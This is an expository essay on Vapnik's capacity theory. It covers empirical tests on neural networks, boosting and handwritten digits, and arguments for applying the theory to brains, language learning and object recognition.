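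| Examples in each set, per unit of h | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.13 |

If sets of 100 examples give an average gap of 0.49, for instance, the VC dimension h is about 50. The method gave the right values for linear classifiers, whose VC dimension is known. Guyon and colleagues had used it before it was published, and the results agreed well with the effective capacity they calculated from curvatures.

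The method keeps the form of the VC bound, but the constants 0.16 and 1.2 came from fitting the curve to experiments, not from a proof. At ten examples per unit of h, the proved bound allows a gap of about 0.63 between training and test error. The fitted curve gives 0.19 for the gap between two samples, even though that gap should normally be larger than the one between training and test error.

In *On the Effective VC Dimension*, Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) acknowledged that the whole approach relies on the hypothesis that real errors follow a formula of the same algebraic form as the bound. They wrote that this hypothesis "calls for a serious discussion" because the bound itself widely overestimates the error. They offered a replacement that bounds the difference in error between a training set and one particular test set, and so does not refer to an underlying source. In *Predicting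 Learning Curves without the Ground Truth Hypothesis*, Bottou, Le Cun and Vapnik (1999) developed this replacement further and argued that it justified a capacity that depends on the data and the algorithm.

The method was much less reliable for multilayer networks. It assumes that training finds the rule with the largest gap, or nearly so, but backpropagation can stall at a poor solution. The measured gap then reflects the difficulty of training as well as the richness of the class. One could argue that effective capacity should include this difficulty, but the measurement also trains the network on an unusual task, in which half the labels are deliberately wrong. A network whose weights stay small while it learns real digits may need large weights to fit flipped labels, so the capacity measured this way may differ from the capacity it used to learn the digits.

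Later work improved the measurement without removing this problem. Shao and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, got more accurate estimates by choosing better sample sizes. McDonald and colleagues proved how far an estimate can be from the true value, assuming the fitted curve is exactly right. To be 95% sure of coming within 5 of a true value of 50, their result requires more than 100 million training runs, although the method seems to need far fewer in practice.

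Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, still defend the VC bound as an account of modern networks, but they concede that the effect of training heuristics on VC dimension is "difficult (or impossible?) to quantify analytically". They also replace the bound's proved constants, 4 and 2, with 1 and 1 because the proved values are too loose for real data. The adjusted bound may well be a good empirical formula, but it is no longer guaranteed to hold.

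### Networks larger than the problem needs

A more direct test is to make a network too big and see whether it predicts worse. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) did this in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, using a teacher network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. They trained student networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on the teacher's outputs and tested them on 5,000 new cases. They ran each size ten times for 500,000 updates, without weight decay or early stopping, so that any overfitting would be visible.

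A student with 10 hidden units could have matched the teacher perfectly, but on average the best students had 30 hidden units when there were 200 examples, and 40 when there were 2,000 or 20,000. No student reached zero training error, although all had enough hidden units to do so.

The larger students predicted better largely because backpropagation trained them more successfully, probably because extra weights offer more ways around the flat regions of the error surface where training stalls. Lawrence and colleagues said that the advantage should disappear if the small networks were trained to perfection, and it did shrink when they compared the best run of each size instead of the average. Weights outnumbered examples only in the condition with 200 examples, where networks of every size predicted rather poorly.

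Their face-recognition experiment is a stronger illustration of the point about weights and examples. They trained networks to tell ten people apart using five photographs of each, then tested them on five more of each. A preprocessing step turned each photograph into nearly 1,300 numbers, so even a small hidden layer meant thousands of weights. With 6 hidden units the network had 7,810 weights, and with 14 it had 18,210, or 364 for every training image. The largest network had the lowest training and test errors. Training all the networks for twice as long made no significant difference.

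Lawrence and colleagues quote a piece of Carnegie Mellon folklore that each weight can comfortably store 1.5 bits, and that a network with spare capacity will memorise its data. The labels of 50 photographs of ten people contain about 166 bits, and the network's 18,210 weights could store about 27,000. By that rule, the network should have memorised the photographs and learned nothing general.

This is a small experiment, since each mistake on 50 test images counts for two percentage points. The comparison between sizes is also a weak test, because with 1,300 inputs even 6 hidden units are enough to fit almost any labelling of 50 images, so the VC bound is vacuous at every size tried. The smaller networks did worse on their training images, so they were underfitting despite this capacity. The experiment does show that a network can have hundreds of weights per example, with no explicit control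 on its capacity, and still recognise new photographs far more often than chance.

Caruana and colleagues ran a broader test on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, modelling a robot arm and steering a car from camera images. They kept the training sets to between 100 and 1,000 examples so that overfitting was possible. They trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 weights, and used early stopping.

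On four of the seven problems, the largest networks did as well as any. On the other three, they did worse than networks of the best size, but the difference was so small that it took many trials to confirm. A network slightly too small generally did worse than one far too large. Even small networks could overfit if they were trained for too long.

To find out why the excess did so little harm, Caruana and colleagues followed a network with 800 hidden units as it trained on the pronunciation task. After each pass they compared its outputs with those of the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units. The large network first came closest to the best 10-unit network, then to the best 25-unit network, and so on. When they were closest, the squared difference between their outputs was about 200 to 400, while the networks' squared error on the task was about 1,600, so they were making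 much the same mistakes. Stopping the large network's training at the right moment therefore gives roughly the function that a smaller network would have learned.

This account resembles Vapnik's. The sets of functions a network can reach with increasing numbers of training passes behave like a series of classes of growing capacity, and early stopping picks one of them. But experimenters chose when to stop by using held-back examples instead of a bound, and they did not use the architecture's VC dimension to make that choice.

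LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, including Vapnik, met the same puzzle at Bell Labs. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, they trained a network with 123,300 weights on 60,000 digits and got a test error of 1.6%. They called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many weights do so well. They conjectured that gradient descent always passes through a phase in which the weights are small and the network is nearly linear, so its capacity increases as the weights grow, but said that better theory and more evidence were "definitely needed".

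Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, also offered small weights as an explanation and cited Bartlett's theorem in support. They found that the distribution of weights shifted towards smaller values as the student network grew. This supports Bartlett's explanation but does not test it. The theorem depends on the sum of the weights entering a unit, which can rise even while the average weight falls, because a larger network has more weights. Lawrence's group reported neither those sums nor the margins. Much of their evidence also came from fitting continuous outputs, whereas Bartlett's theorem concerns classification.

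Oversized networks sometimes overfitted. When Lawrence and colleagues trained networks on 6 points from a sine curve instead of 21, three hidden units were enough to overfit. Their 1996 report also cites experiments by Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues, in which student networks with up to 256 weights overfitted strongly on classification tasks when there were few examples. Whether excess capacity harms generalisation seems to depend on the noise, the smoothness of the target and the length of training, none of which enters into the VC dimension.

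### Boosting and the margin explanation

Experiments on boosting tested the margin theory more thoroughly than any others of the decade, because researchers could vary the margins directly. AdaBoost, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, trains a series of simple classifiers, often small decision trees. After each round it gives more weight to the examples the latest classifier got wrong, so the next one concentrates on them. It then combines the classifiers' predictions by weighted vote.

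Every round of boosting makes the combined classifier more complicated, and Freund and Schapire's analysis, which used VC dimension, suggested that too many rounds would cause overfitting. Often this did not happen. For example, in *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee boosted decision trees on a standard set of printed letters, with 16,000 examples for training and 4,000 for testing. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%.

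| Rounds | Training error | Test error | Examples with margin of 0.5 or less | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.55 |

The training error was zero after five rounds, but a further 995 rounds cut the test error by more than half, even though the trees by then had over two million nodes in total. An account based only on training error and the size of the classifier would predict that the test error would rise.

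The explanation they proposed is that the votes were still becoming more decisive. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one, so it runs from −1 to +1. AdaBoost concentrates on the examples with the narrowest margins, and it goes on widening them after all the labels are right. The group proved that, with high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term of order

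√(d (ln(m/d))² / (mθ²)),

where d is the VC dimension of the simple classifiers, not of the combined vote. The number of rounds does not appear.

The theorem explains the direction of the effect, but its bound is as loose as other margin bounds. With 16,000 examples, θ = 0.5 and a d of only 20, the added term is 0.47 even if the unstated constant is 1. The trees in the letter experiment averaged about 2,000 nodes each, so their d must have been much larger than 20.

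Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, tested the explanation more stringently in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, published in 1999. If wide margins cause low test error, an algorithm that widens them further should do better. Breiman designed arc-gv, which differs from AdaBoost mainly in how it weights the votes, and proved that its smallest margin approaches the largest value possible. Breiman limited both algorithms to trees with the same number of leaves to keep the trees equally complex. Arc-gv produced wider margins than AdaBoost across almost the whole training set, but its test error was usually higher. Breiman concluded that the margin theory could not be the explanation.

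Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans had reported a similar result in *Boosting in the Limit* in 1998. They used linear programming to find vote weights that made the smallest margin as large as possible, and the test error rose more often than it fell. They also found that AdaBoost sometimes overfits if it runs for long enough.

Lev Reyzin and Schapire defended the margin theory against Breiman seven years later, in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They repeated the experiments and examined the trees. A tree with 16 leaves can be balanced, with every leaf four splits from the top, or it can be a chain up to 15 splits deep. Arc-gv's trees were consistently deeper than AdaBoost's, and Reyzin and Schapire argued that deeper trees are more complex even when the number of leaves is the same. The theory's bound depends on the complexity of the simple classifiers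 as well as on the margins, so the deeper trees could have offset the benefit of arc-gv's wider margins.

They then repeated the comparison with "stumps", trees that make a single split and so cannot differ in depth. Arc-gv's smallest margin was again larger than AdaBoost's, and its test error was again higher. But this time AdaBoost had wider margins on most of the other examples. Arc-gv had increased the smallest margins slightly while reducing most of the others considerably.

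This reply is fairly convincing, because the 1998 theorem concerned the share of examples below a chosen margin. Others had simplified this to the smallest margin, which a single hard or mislabelled example can determine. A similar trade-off may also explain Grove and Schuurmans's result. The difference in tree depth is weaker evidence, because Reyzin and Schapire looked for it after the prediction had failed, and depth is only a rough measure of complexity. The exchange is consistent with the qualitative claim that, for simple classifiers of similar complexity, wider margins on most of the examples go with lower test error. It does not support the simpler advice to make the smallest margin as large as possible.

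### Handwritten digits

The experiments that persuaded the most people were benchmarks in which Bell Labs tested support vector machines and neural networks on the same handwritten digits. LeCun and colleagues describe how the test sets developed.

The first set contained 1,200 digits handwritten by twelve friends of the researchers, and it soon proved too easy. The second came from US postal codes and had 7,064 digits for training and 2,007 for testing. The automatic process that separated the digits left about 2% of the test digits unrecognisable, so no machine could get close to zero errors.

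Cortes and Vapnik reported error rates on the postal digits of 12.0% for a linear SVM, 4.7% for a polynomial kernel of degree 2, and between 4.2% and 4.4% for degrees 3 to 7. LeNet 1, the Bell Labs network, had an error rate of 5.1%. On about 2,000 digits, the best SVM made roughly 84 mistakes and the network 102. Each count could easily vary by ten through chance, so the SVM's lead was only suggestive.

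The third set arose from a failure of the theory's central assumption, that training and test data come from the same source. In a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), many entrants with error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training set did much worse on the official test. Census workers had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. LeCun and colleagues explained that their methods, which relied on structural risk minimisation, needed training and test data from one source. They therefore mixed the two groups' digits to make a new set, MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and a test set from the same mixture, of which they used 10,000 digits. MNIST went on to become the most familiar benchmark in machine learning.

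| Classifier | Test error on MNIST | Knowledge of images built in |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.4% | Slant removed |
| Nearest neighbours (three) | 2.4% | Slant removed |
| LeNet 1, about 3,000 weights | 1.7% | Architecture |
| Ordinary network, 123,300 weights | 1.6% | Slant removed |
| SVM, polynomial of degree 4 | 1.1% | Slant removed |
| Nearest neighbours with tangent distance | 1.1% | Distance ignores small distortions |
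| LeNet 4, about 17,000 weights | 1.1% | Architecture |
| LeNet 5, about 60,000 weights | 0.9% | Architecture, distorted copies |
| Three LeNet 4 networks, boosted | 0.7% | Architecture, distorted copies |

An error of 1.1% is 110 mistakes, give or take about ten, so the three classifiers at 1.1% are tied, and the two with lower error rates are only modestly better. The LeNets are convolutional networks, in which each unit in the early layers takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. This builds in the knowledge that a stroke means much the same wherever it appears. The SVM had no such knowledge built in. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) pointed out that it would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Matching a network that specialists had designed for the job was a remarkable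 achievement for a general-purpose method.

Researchers at Bell Labs also tried to use the theory to choose a classifier's polynomial degree before testing it. In *Extracting Support Data for a Given Task* (1995), Bernhard Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik trained a separate classifier for each postal digit, estimated capacity from the margin at each polynomial degree, and picked the degree with the lowest estimate. They reported that this predicted, without any test data, which classifier would generalise best.

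The prediction was easy to meet, however, because the overall error varied by only 0.2 percentage points, or four test digits, from degree 3 to degree 7. Any rule that avoided the lowest degrees would have looked successful. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik also found that polynomial, Gaussian and sigmoid kernels gave nearly the same error and relied on largely the same support vectors, so the choice of kernel mattered about as little as the degree. The flat error is more impressive, since anyone who judged capacity by counting features would have expected very poor generalisation at degree 7, while the margin argument allowed for the good results that were found.

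The SVM's good score supports the theory to some extent, since Vapnik derived the method from the theory and the method might have failed. But other classifiers in the table did as well without being derived from it. The tangent-distance classifier, a form of nearest neighbours, which has an infinite VC dimension, tied with the SVM. LeNet 4 also tied with it, although its training neither maximised a margin nor minimised a bound. The theory's numerical bounds were far from the 1.1% error rate, apart from the average-case limit that comes from counting support vectors.

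A better test would keep the kernel and the data and remove only the search for the widest margin. Freund and Schapire came close to this in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, published in 1999. They gave Rosenblatt's perceptron the same kind of polynomial kernel, combined the predictions of its successive versions by vote, and ran it on MNIST. It performed almost as well as the SVM. Maximising the margin therefore seems to have helped only a little, which fits the error bound for the perceptron, and most of the success seems to have come from a kernel that suited digits.

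The later records seem to be due to the use of knowledge about images. By 1998 an SVM also trained on shifted copies of its support vectors had an error of 0.8%, the same as LeNet 5 trained with distorted copies of the images. Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf reduced the SVM's error to 0.56% in 2002 by using more copies of this kind. In 2003 Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt reached 0.4% with a convolutional network and elastic distortions, which imitate the wobble of a writer's hand.

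Simard, Steinkraus and Platt also trained an ordinary network with 800 hidden units and about 636,000 weights, more than ten for every original image. Its error was 1.6% on the plain digits and 0.7% with elastic distortions. The distorted copies were not independent draws from the source, which the theorems require, so a capacity theorist could not explain the improvement simply by the larger number of examples. The copies helped because the designers already knew which changes preserve a digit's identity.

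## Arguments for applying the theory to brains

The experiments of the 1990s tested machines, but Vapnik's theorems apply to any learner with a class of possible rules and a supply of suitable examples, whether it is made of silicon or neurons. Some researchers therefore used this kind of statistical reasoning to argue that a brain cannot begin as a blank slate.

### From the theorem to the animal

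Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a class of rules has infinite VC dimension, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data. If the VC dimension is a finite number h, the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to h.
2. An animal learns from a limited number of examples, which are independent draws from a fixed source.
3. Animals nevertheless generalise well.
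4. Therefore a brain must have limited capacity, or built-in constraints on what it learns.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the theorem concerns the worst possible source of data, and an animal only has to learn in the world it lives in. The nearest-neighbour method has infinite VC dimension and still works well on many problems.

A weaker conclusion does follow. If coin tosses had decided which kinds of berry are poisonous, no animal could do better than chance on a kind it had never tried. An animal that does better in the real world must therefore favour some rules over others that fit its experience equally well, and the rules it favours must suit that world. But this preference could be as general as expecting similar berries to have similar effects, and the animal might have learned it earlier in life instead of inheriting it.

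The premise that examples are independent is false, because successive glimpses usually show nearly the same scene. If each scene lasts for 100 identical glimpses, 10,000 glimpses count as only 100 examples, and for a VC dimension of 10 the VC bound adds 0.67 to the training error instead of 0.10. But an animal can also choose what to examine, which may reduce the number of examples it needs. Suppose fruit is ripe above a certain softness, and an animal has to find that level to within 1% of the range. Testing fruit at random takes on the order of 100 tries, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes seven. The lack of independence can therefore increase or reduce the need for built-in constraints.

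The source of an animal's examples changes with the seasons and as the animal moves. The theory gives no guarantee in such cases, as the entrants in the NIST digit competition discovered when the test digits came from different writers than the training digits.

Vapnik showed little interest in this argument, and the remark about birds and aeroplanes is not a claim about how brains work. Other people argued that the theory applied to brains.

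### Bias, variance and the blank slate

The fullest version came from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Their argument relies less on VC dimension than on splitting a learner's error into two parts. Let g(x) be the average correct answer for an input x, and let f(x) be the answer a learner gives after training. Different training sets produce different answers, so the averages below are over all training sets of a given size:

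average of (f(x) − g(x))² = (average f(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − average f(x))².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the learner's average answer is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answer depends on the particular examples it saw.

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and four training sets lead a flexible learner to answer 6, 14, 8 and 12. Its average answer is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 10. A learner that ignores the data and always answers 8 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is smaller.

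A blank slate, which can learn almost anything, has low bias and therefore high variance. More examples reduce the variance, but Geman and colleagues argued that for hard problems of perception nobody could ever collect enough. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible 16 × 16 images with only black and white pixels. Training examples will never cover them all, so the learner has to extrapolate, and the way it does so may be unrelated to the problem. They concluded that the designer has to "prewire the important generalizations", which makes the machine harder to build but easier to train.

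They tested this on handwritten digits from Bell Labs. The nearest-neighbour method needs a measure of how much two images differ, and the simplest is the number of pixels that don't match. A vertical stroke 16 pixels tall and one pixel wide then differs by 32 pixels from the same stroke moved one pixel sideways, but by only 16 from a blank image. They replaced this measure with one of how much an image must bend or stretch to match the other, which counts a sideways shift as no difference. The nearest-neighbour method with pixel counting did almost exactly as well as a backpropagation network, and the nearest-neighbour method with the new measure did significantly better than both.

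This is good evidence that the right built-in knowledge can replace many examples. It is weaker evidence about brains, because better digit recognition does not show that neurons compute the new measure, even though a theory of how neurons represent patterns inspired that measure.

Geman and colleagues knew that the brain might seem to contradict their argument. Children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, so fast and reliable learning is evidently possible. They replied that brains manage this by giving up generality. If evolution had already provided a representation of objects that stays the same when they move or turn, learning to recognise a new object would only require storing its name. But a brain relying on this representation alone could not tell whether an object was upside down. They concluded that learning from a nearly blank slate may matter little in biology,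 and that the hard problem is to identify what is built in.

They were too pessimistic about machines. They thought that learning to recognise objects in real scenes would take too many examples to be feasible, and that "categorization must be largely built in". Twenty years later, deep networks learned to do it from about a million labelled photographs. Those networks were convolutional, which built in some knowledge of images but not the categories.

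One of their own examples also suggests that the need for constraints depends on what the learner is trying to do. General Motors had records of 470 metal castings, each described by 80 process settings. This was far too little data to learn how the settings determine success in general, but a standard statistical method still found a range of settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75%. This was possible because the company needed only one range that worked. An animal may often be in the same position, since it needs a behaviour that succeeds, not a complete model of its surroundings.

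In *Learning in brains and machines*, Poggio and Shelton (2000) described learning as "arguably at the very core of the problem of intelligence, both biological and artificial", and reported ten years of work that combined mathematics, engineering and neuroscience. Their account gave a reason to study brains and machines together, but it did not show that the same theorems explain both.

### Language

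Partha Niyogi and Robert Berwick of MIT used VC dimension to argue for innate constraints on language. A grammar divides strings of words into sentences and non-sentences, so a set of possible grammars is a hypothesis class. If every finite collection of strings is a possible language, then however the strings in a finite set are marked plus or minus, some language contains exactly those marked plus. The class therefore shatters every finite set of strings, and its VC dimension is infinite. Restricting the class to a standard type of formal grammar, such as the context-free grammars used for programming languages, leaves the VC dimension infinite, because each of these types can generate every finite language.

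Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition proposed that children are born knowing the general form of grammar and need to learn only a limited number of yes-or-no settings, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. Thirty settings give about a billion possible grammars. By Chervonenkis's 1963 formula, about 510 examples are enough to find, with 99% probability, a grammar that errs on at most 5% of cases.

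The calculation simplifies the problem by assuming that somebody labels each string as grammatical or not. Children hear mostly grammatical sentences, and people rarely tell them which strings are ungrammatical. This makes their task harder, which if anything strengthens the case for some constraint.

However, the constraint need not be specific to language. McAllester's theorem allows a learner to consider infinitely many grammars, provided that it gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. Longer grammars need more examples, so no single number of examples is enough for all of them, but each can still be learnable. An infinite VC dimension therefore shows that a child needs some preference among grammars, but not that the child needs an innate grammar.

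Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the view that grammar is innate in the interview *What is AI?* (AIhub, 2022), saying Chomsky thought language unlearnable because he "couldn't see any good way to do the learning". This dismissal is unfair to the argument from VC dimension, which applies to every method of learning, including those nobody has thought of. Large language models are a better reply to that argument, because they have learned fluent grammar without having it built in. But they learned from many thousands of times more words than a child hears, so they don't show what a child needs in order to learn from so few.

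### Learning from a few examples

Poggio himself raised one of the main objections to comparing brains with the learning machines the theory describes. In *The Mathematics of Learning*, Poggio and Smale (2003) wrote that their algorithms could learn to recognise objects from a few thousand labelled images, whereas a child or a monkey can learn the same task from just a few examples.

The theory allows for this, because a learner can succeed with few examples if it has few rules to choose from. Five yes-or-no labels provide at most five bits of information, enough to choose between 32 possibilities. If a child learns a new category from five labelled objects, most of the explanation must therefore lie in what the child already knows, what evolution has provided, or how the objects look.

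Poggio and Smale replied similarly that evolution has probably done part of the learning, and that engineers do the same for a machine when they choose how to represent its inputs. Machines can also sometimes learn from small samples. Poggio and Smale mentioned programs that diagnose types of cancer from the activity of about 20,000 genes after training on only about 50 patients. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the task and the representation, not simply on whether the learner is a brain or a machine.

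Evolution can't have specified the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons), so even if the whole genome were used to specify them, there would be only one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. Evolution can therefore only have supplied general rules for wiring and learning.

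Poggio and Smale also pointed to unlabelled examples. A child sees many objects that nobody names, and may learn from them which features tend to occur together before hearing any labels. They considered this an important direction for research but said no satisfactory theory yet explained when unlabelled data help. The mathematician Donald Geman had suggested that theorists should study what happens as the number of examples goes to zero rather than to infinity.

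### More synapses than experiences

Hinton's objection starts from the number of synapses in the brain. In the AIhub interview, he put this at about 100 trillion, and the number of times a person's eyes come to rest on something in a lifetime at about 10 billion. If each synapse is an adjustable weight and each fixation is a training example, the brain has 10,000 weights per example. A common variant of the argument is based on seconds instead of fixations, assuming a life of about a billion seconds, or 32 years.

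| Synapses | Experiences | Synapses per experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, whole brain | 10¹⁰ fixations | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁴, whole brain | 10⁹ seconds | 100,000 |
| 10¹², object recognition only | 10¹⁰ fixations | 100 |

The figure in the last row comes from Hinton's talk *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, which put the human object recognition system at about a trillion synapses. This comparison is fairer because most of the brain's synapses are not used for visual recognition. Synapses still outnumber examples a hundred to one.

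A network with 10¹⁴ weights would need 10¹⁵ examples to reach 90% accuracy by Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, which is 100,000 times the number of fixations Hinton allows for a lifetime. If brains are anything like ordinary networks, counting their weights is a very poor way to predict how well they generalise.

To check that such a ratio works, Hinton tried it on MNIST with a network that he said had roughly half a billion weights. The exact figure at 10,000 weights for each of the 60,000 training digits would be 600 million. The network still worked, and Hinton's explanation was that it soon makes no errors on the training digits and then stops learning, so most of its capacity goes unused. Caruana and colleagues gave the same explanation for their oversized networks. Later in the conversation, Hinton was less sure, saying "it would be very nice if we really understood" why large networks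 find real regularities instead of some random way to fit the data.

The number of synapses is a strong objection to explaining learning in brains by the number of weights, or by a VC dimension that grows with it. The objection doesn't apply to explanations in which the number of weights hardly matters, such as those based on margins or on Bartlett's limit on the sum of the weights. However, nobody has calculated the margin or the sum of the weights for a brain.

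Counting each fixation as a single example may also understate how much data a brain receives. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each fixation delivers about a million numbers. Over a lifetime that adds up to 10¹⁶ numbers, or 100 for every synapse. Much of this is repetition, since neighbouring points in a scene look alike and so do successive glimpses, but a brain that learns by predicting what it will see still has far more to learn from than one that learns only from labels. Hinton drew a similar conclusion in the talk on object recognition, arguing that a system with so many weights has to learn its features from unlabelled examples, "as the cortex does".

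Animals also differ from networks because they have most experiences only once. A network trained repeatedly on the same 60,000 digits can memorise them, so its training error can be low even when it generalises poorly. If a learner predicts each new case before learning from it, its running error rate measures its performance on new cases, however many weights it has. Large capacity can still make such a learner slow to improve.

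### One layer in the theory, many in the cortex

Poggio and Smale were also puzzled that the visual cortex is strongly hierarchical, with each area processing the output of earlier ones, while the kernel machines in their theory have a single hidden layer. They could find nothing in the theory that generally favoured several layers over one, although hierarchical systems often did better in practice. For instance, a face-detection system that first located parts such as eyes and noses and then combined the results outperformed a single classifier trained on whole faces. In *Learning*, a later set of slides, Poggio called the hierarchy of the cortex "a challenge to (classical) learning theory".

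Poggio and Smale suggested that hierarchy might also explain how people learn from few examples. If a hard task breaks down into simple ones, each layer learns only a simple task and may need few examples.

Restricting a learner to tree-structured functions could greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. The class of all yes-or-no functions of 32 yes-or-no inputs can label the 2³² possible combinations of inputs in any way, so its VC dimension is about 4.3 billion. Now suppose the function is a tree in which 16 units each combine two inputs, eight units combine the results in pairs, and so on up to a single output. Four bits are enough to specify how each of the 31 units responds to its two inputs, so 124 bits specify the whole function, and the VC dimension of the class of such trees is at most 124. By Chervonenkis's formula, about 1,800 examples are then enough to get the error below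 5% with a 1% risk of failure, provided that the learner can find a tree that fits them.

Capacity theory can therefore justify a hierarchy, but only if the task has this form and the learner has built-in information about which inputs belong together. That information is a constraint of the kind Geman and colleagues had in mind. Poggio's slides suggest that the cortex may be hierarchical because the visual world is organised that way in space and time.

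### Poggio's position in 2026

Poggio now regards the puzzle as solved. In the podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Poggio admitted having been wrong to doubt deep networks. Poggio had doubted them partly because the theory of the time didn't seem to require depth, and partly because backpropagation did not look like something neurons could do.

The new explanation is "compositional sparsity", which means that a function is a combination of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, as in the tree above. A deep network can approximate such a function with a feasible number of parameters, whereas approximating a function of 1,000 variables without this structure to within 10% could take as many as 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Poggio and colleagues proved that every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time is compositionally sparse.

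Poggio still argues, as in the 1990s, that a network generalises when it can represent the target with relatively few parameters, and he now offers a reason why few are enough. But "relatively few" means few compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Asked about networks with more weights than training examples, he called the question "tricky" and said that without compositional sparsity the number of weights would be far larger still. His answer explains how such networks can exist at all, but not why a network with ten or a hundred weights per example doesn't just memorise its data.

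The theorem is also too general to explain learning by itself. A good cipher is quick to compute, so it is compositionally sparse, but it is designed so that nobody can learn it from examples of its inputs and outputs. Poggio acknowledged part of this difficulty. Each simple function is easy to learn from its own inputs and outputs, but training the whole network from only its first input and final output may be hard. Poggio thinks language models avoid some of this difficulty because they learn to predict one word at a time, so each step is closer to one of the simple functions.

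Poggio was more tentative about brains. The theorem covers whatever a computer can do efficiently, and nobody knows whether that includes everything a brain does. He guessed that the cortex is probably compositional, while older structures such as the basal ganglia may not be. Evolution might have supplied the architectures, each with its own range of learnable functions, and the animal would then learn within them. This would fit the limited information in the genome, which could describe a pattern of wiring but not its trillions of individual connections.

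Poggio told the interviewer that he knew of no evidence from any species that brains work this way. He also described a possible substitute for backpropagation that neurons could carry out, but said that only experiments could show whether they do.

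## Evidence from neurons and behaviour

Poggio said in 2026 that he knew of no evidence that brains work as his newest theory proposes. In the 1990s, though, he and his collaborators had experimental support for a narrower idea, that the brain recognises an object by comparing it with stored examples. Evidence for this idea can be mistaken for evidence for Vapnik's theory, because the idea came from a learning machine closely related to the SVM. That machine has two separable parts, a set of units tuned to examples and a penalty that limits capacity, and most of the experiments tested only the tuned units.

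### A network built from examples

A regularisation network learns the function f that minimises

(1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The first term is the average squared error on the m training examples. The second is large for functions that vary rapidly, and λ sets how much that matters. Whatever the data, the solution has the form

f(x) = Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where K is a kernel, often a Gaussian. As in an SVM, each hidden unit compares the input with one stored example, xᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, it responds most strongly when the two are alike.

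Theodoros Evgeniou, Massimiliano Pontil and Poggio showed in *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (2000) that the SVM minimises almost the same expression, but replaces the squared error with a loss that ignores examples classified correctly by a sufficient margin. This typically makes most of the weights cᵢ zero. They also related both methods to structural risk minimisation. Limiting ‖f‖ limits a scale-dependent version of the VC dimension, so the penalty on ‖f‖ controls the network's capacity.

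Poggio and Shelton illustrated the network in *Machine Learning, Machine Vision, and the Brain* (1999) with a bent paper clip and four stored views. Suppose the views are 90° apart as the clip turns about a vertical axis, and a unit's response at an angle d from its stored view is exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 29°. A real network would compare image features, such as the positions of the clip's corners, instead of angles. The network should output 1 for each stored view. Each view excites its own unit fully and the two neighbouring units by less than 1%, so without a penalty all four weights are about 0.98. Halfway between two stored views, two units each respond at 0.30, so the output is 0.59. If other paper clips hardly excite the units, a threshold of 0.5 distinguishes the familiar clip from the others at every angle. With only one stored view, the output would fall below 0.5 at about 34° from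 that view.

Adding a penalty changes the network's weights and output but not the responses of its hidden units. If λ is 0.25, the weights drop from 0.98 to 0.50 and the output roughly halves at every angle. An experimenter who recorded only from the hidden units could not tell whether the network had a penalty.

### How people recognise new views

The leading theories of the 1980s held that people recognise objects using three-dimensional models in memory. *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994) compared their predictions with those of theories based on stored views. If the brain stores a model that does not depend on viewpoint, people should recognise an object equally well from any angle, provided they can see its parts. If it stores views and interpolates between them, recognition should get worse as the viewpoint moves away from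 the familiar ones.

Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman had tested this in *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition* (1992). They showed people computer-generated objects from two viewpoints 75° apart, then tested them on views between the two, views beyond them on the same circle, and views from a perpendicular direction. People made the fewest errors on views between the two, more on views beyond them, and the most on perpendicular views, as interpolation predicts. Another theory, in which the brain forms weighted sums of the stored views' coordinates, predicted that people would do equally well between the two views and beyond them.

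In later experiments, Bülthoff and colleagues found that seeing the objects in stereoscopic depth helped only partially. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from either pattern, because someone who has stored many views of an object will recognise it from any angle, and a person who will eventually form a three-dimensional model may depend on familiar views at first.

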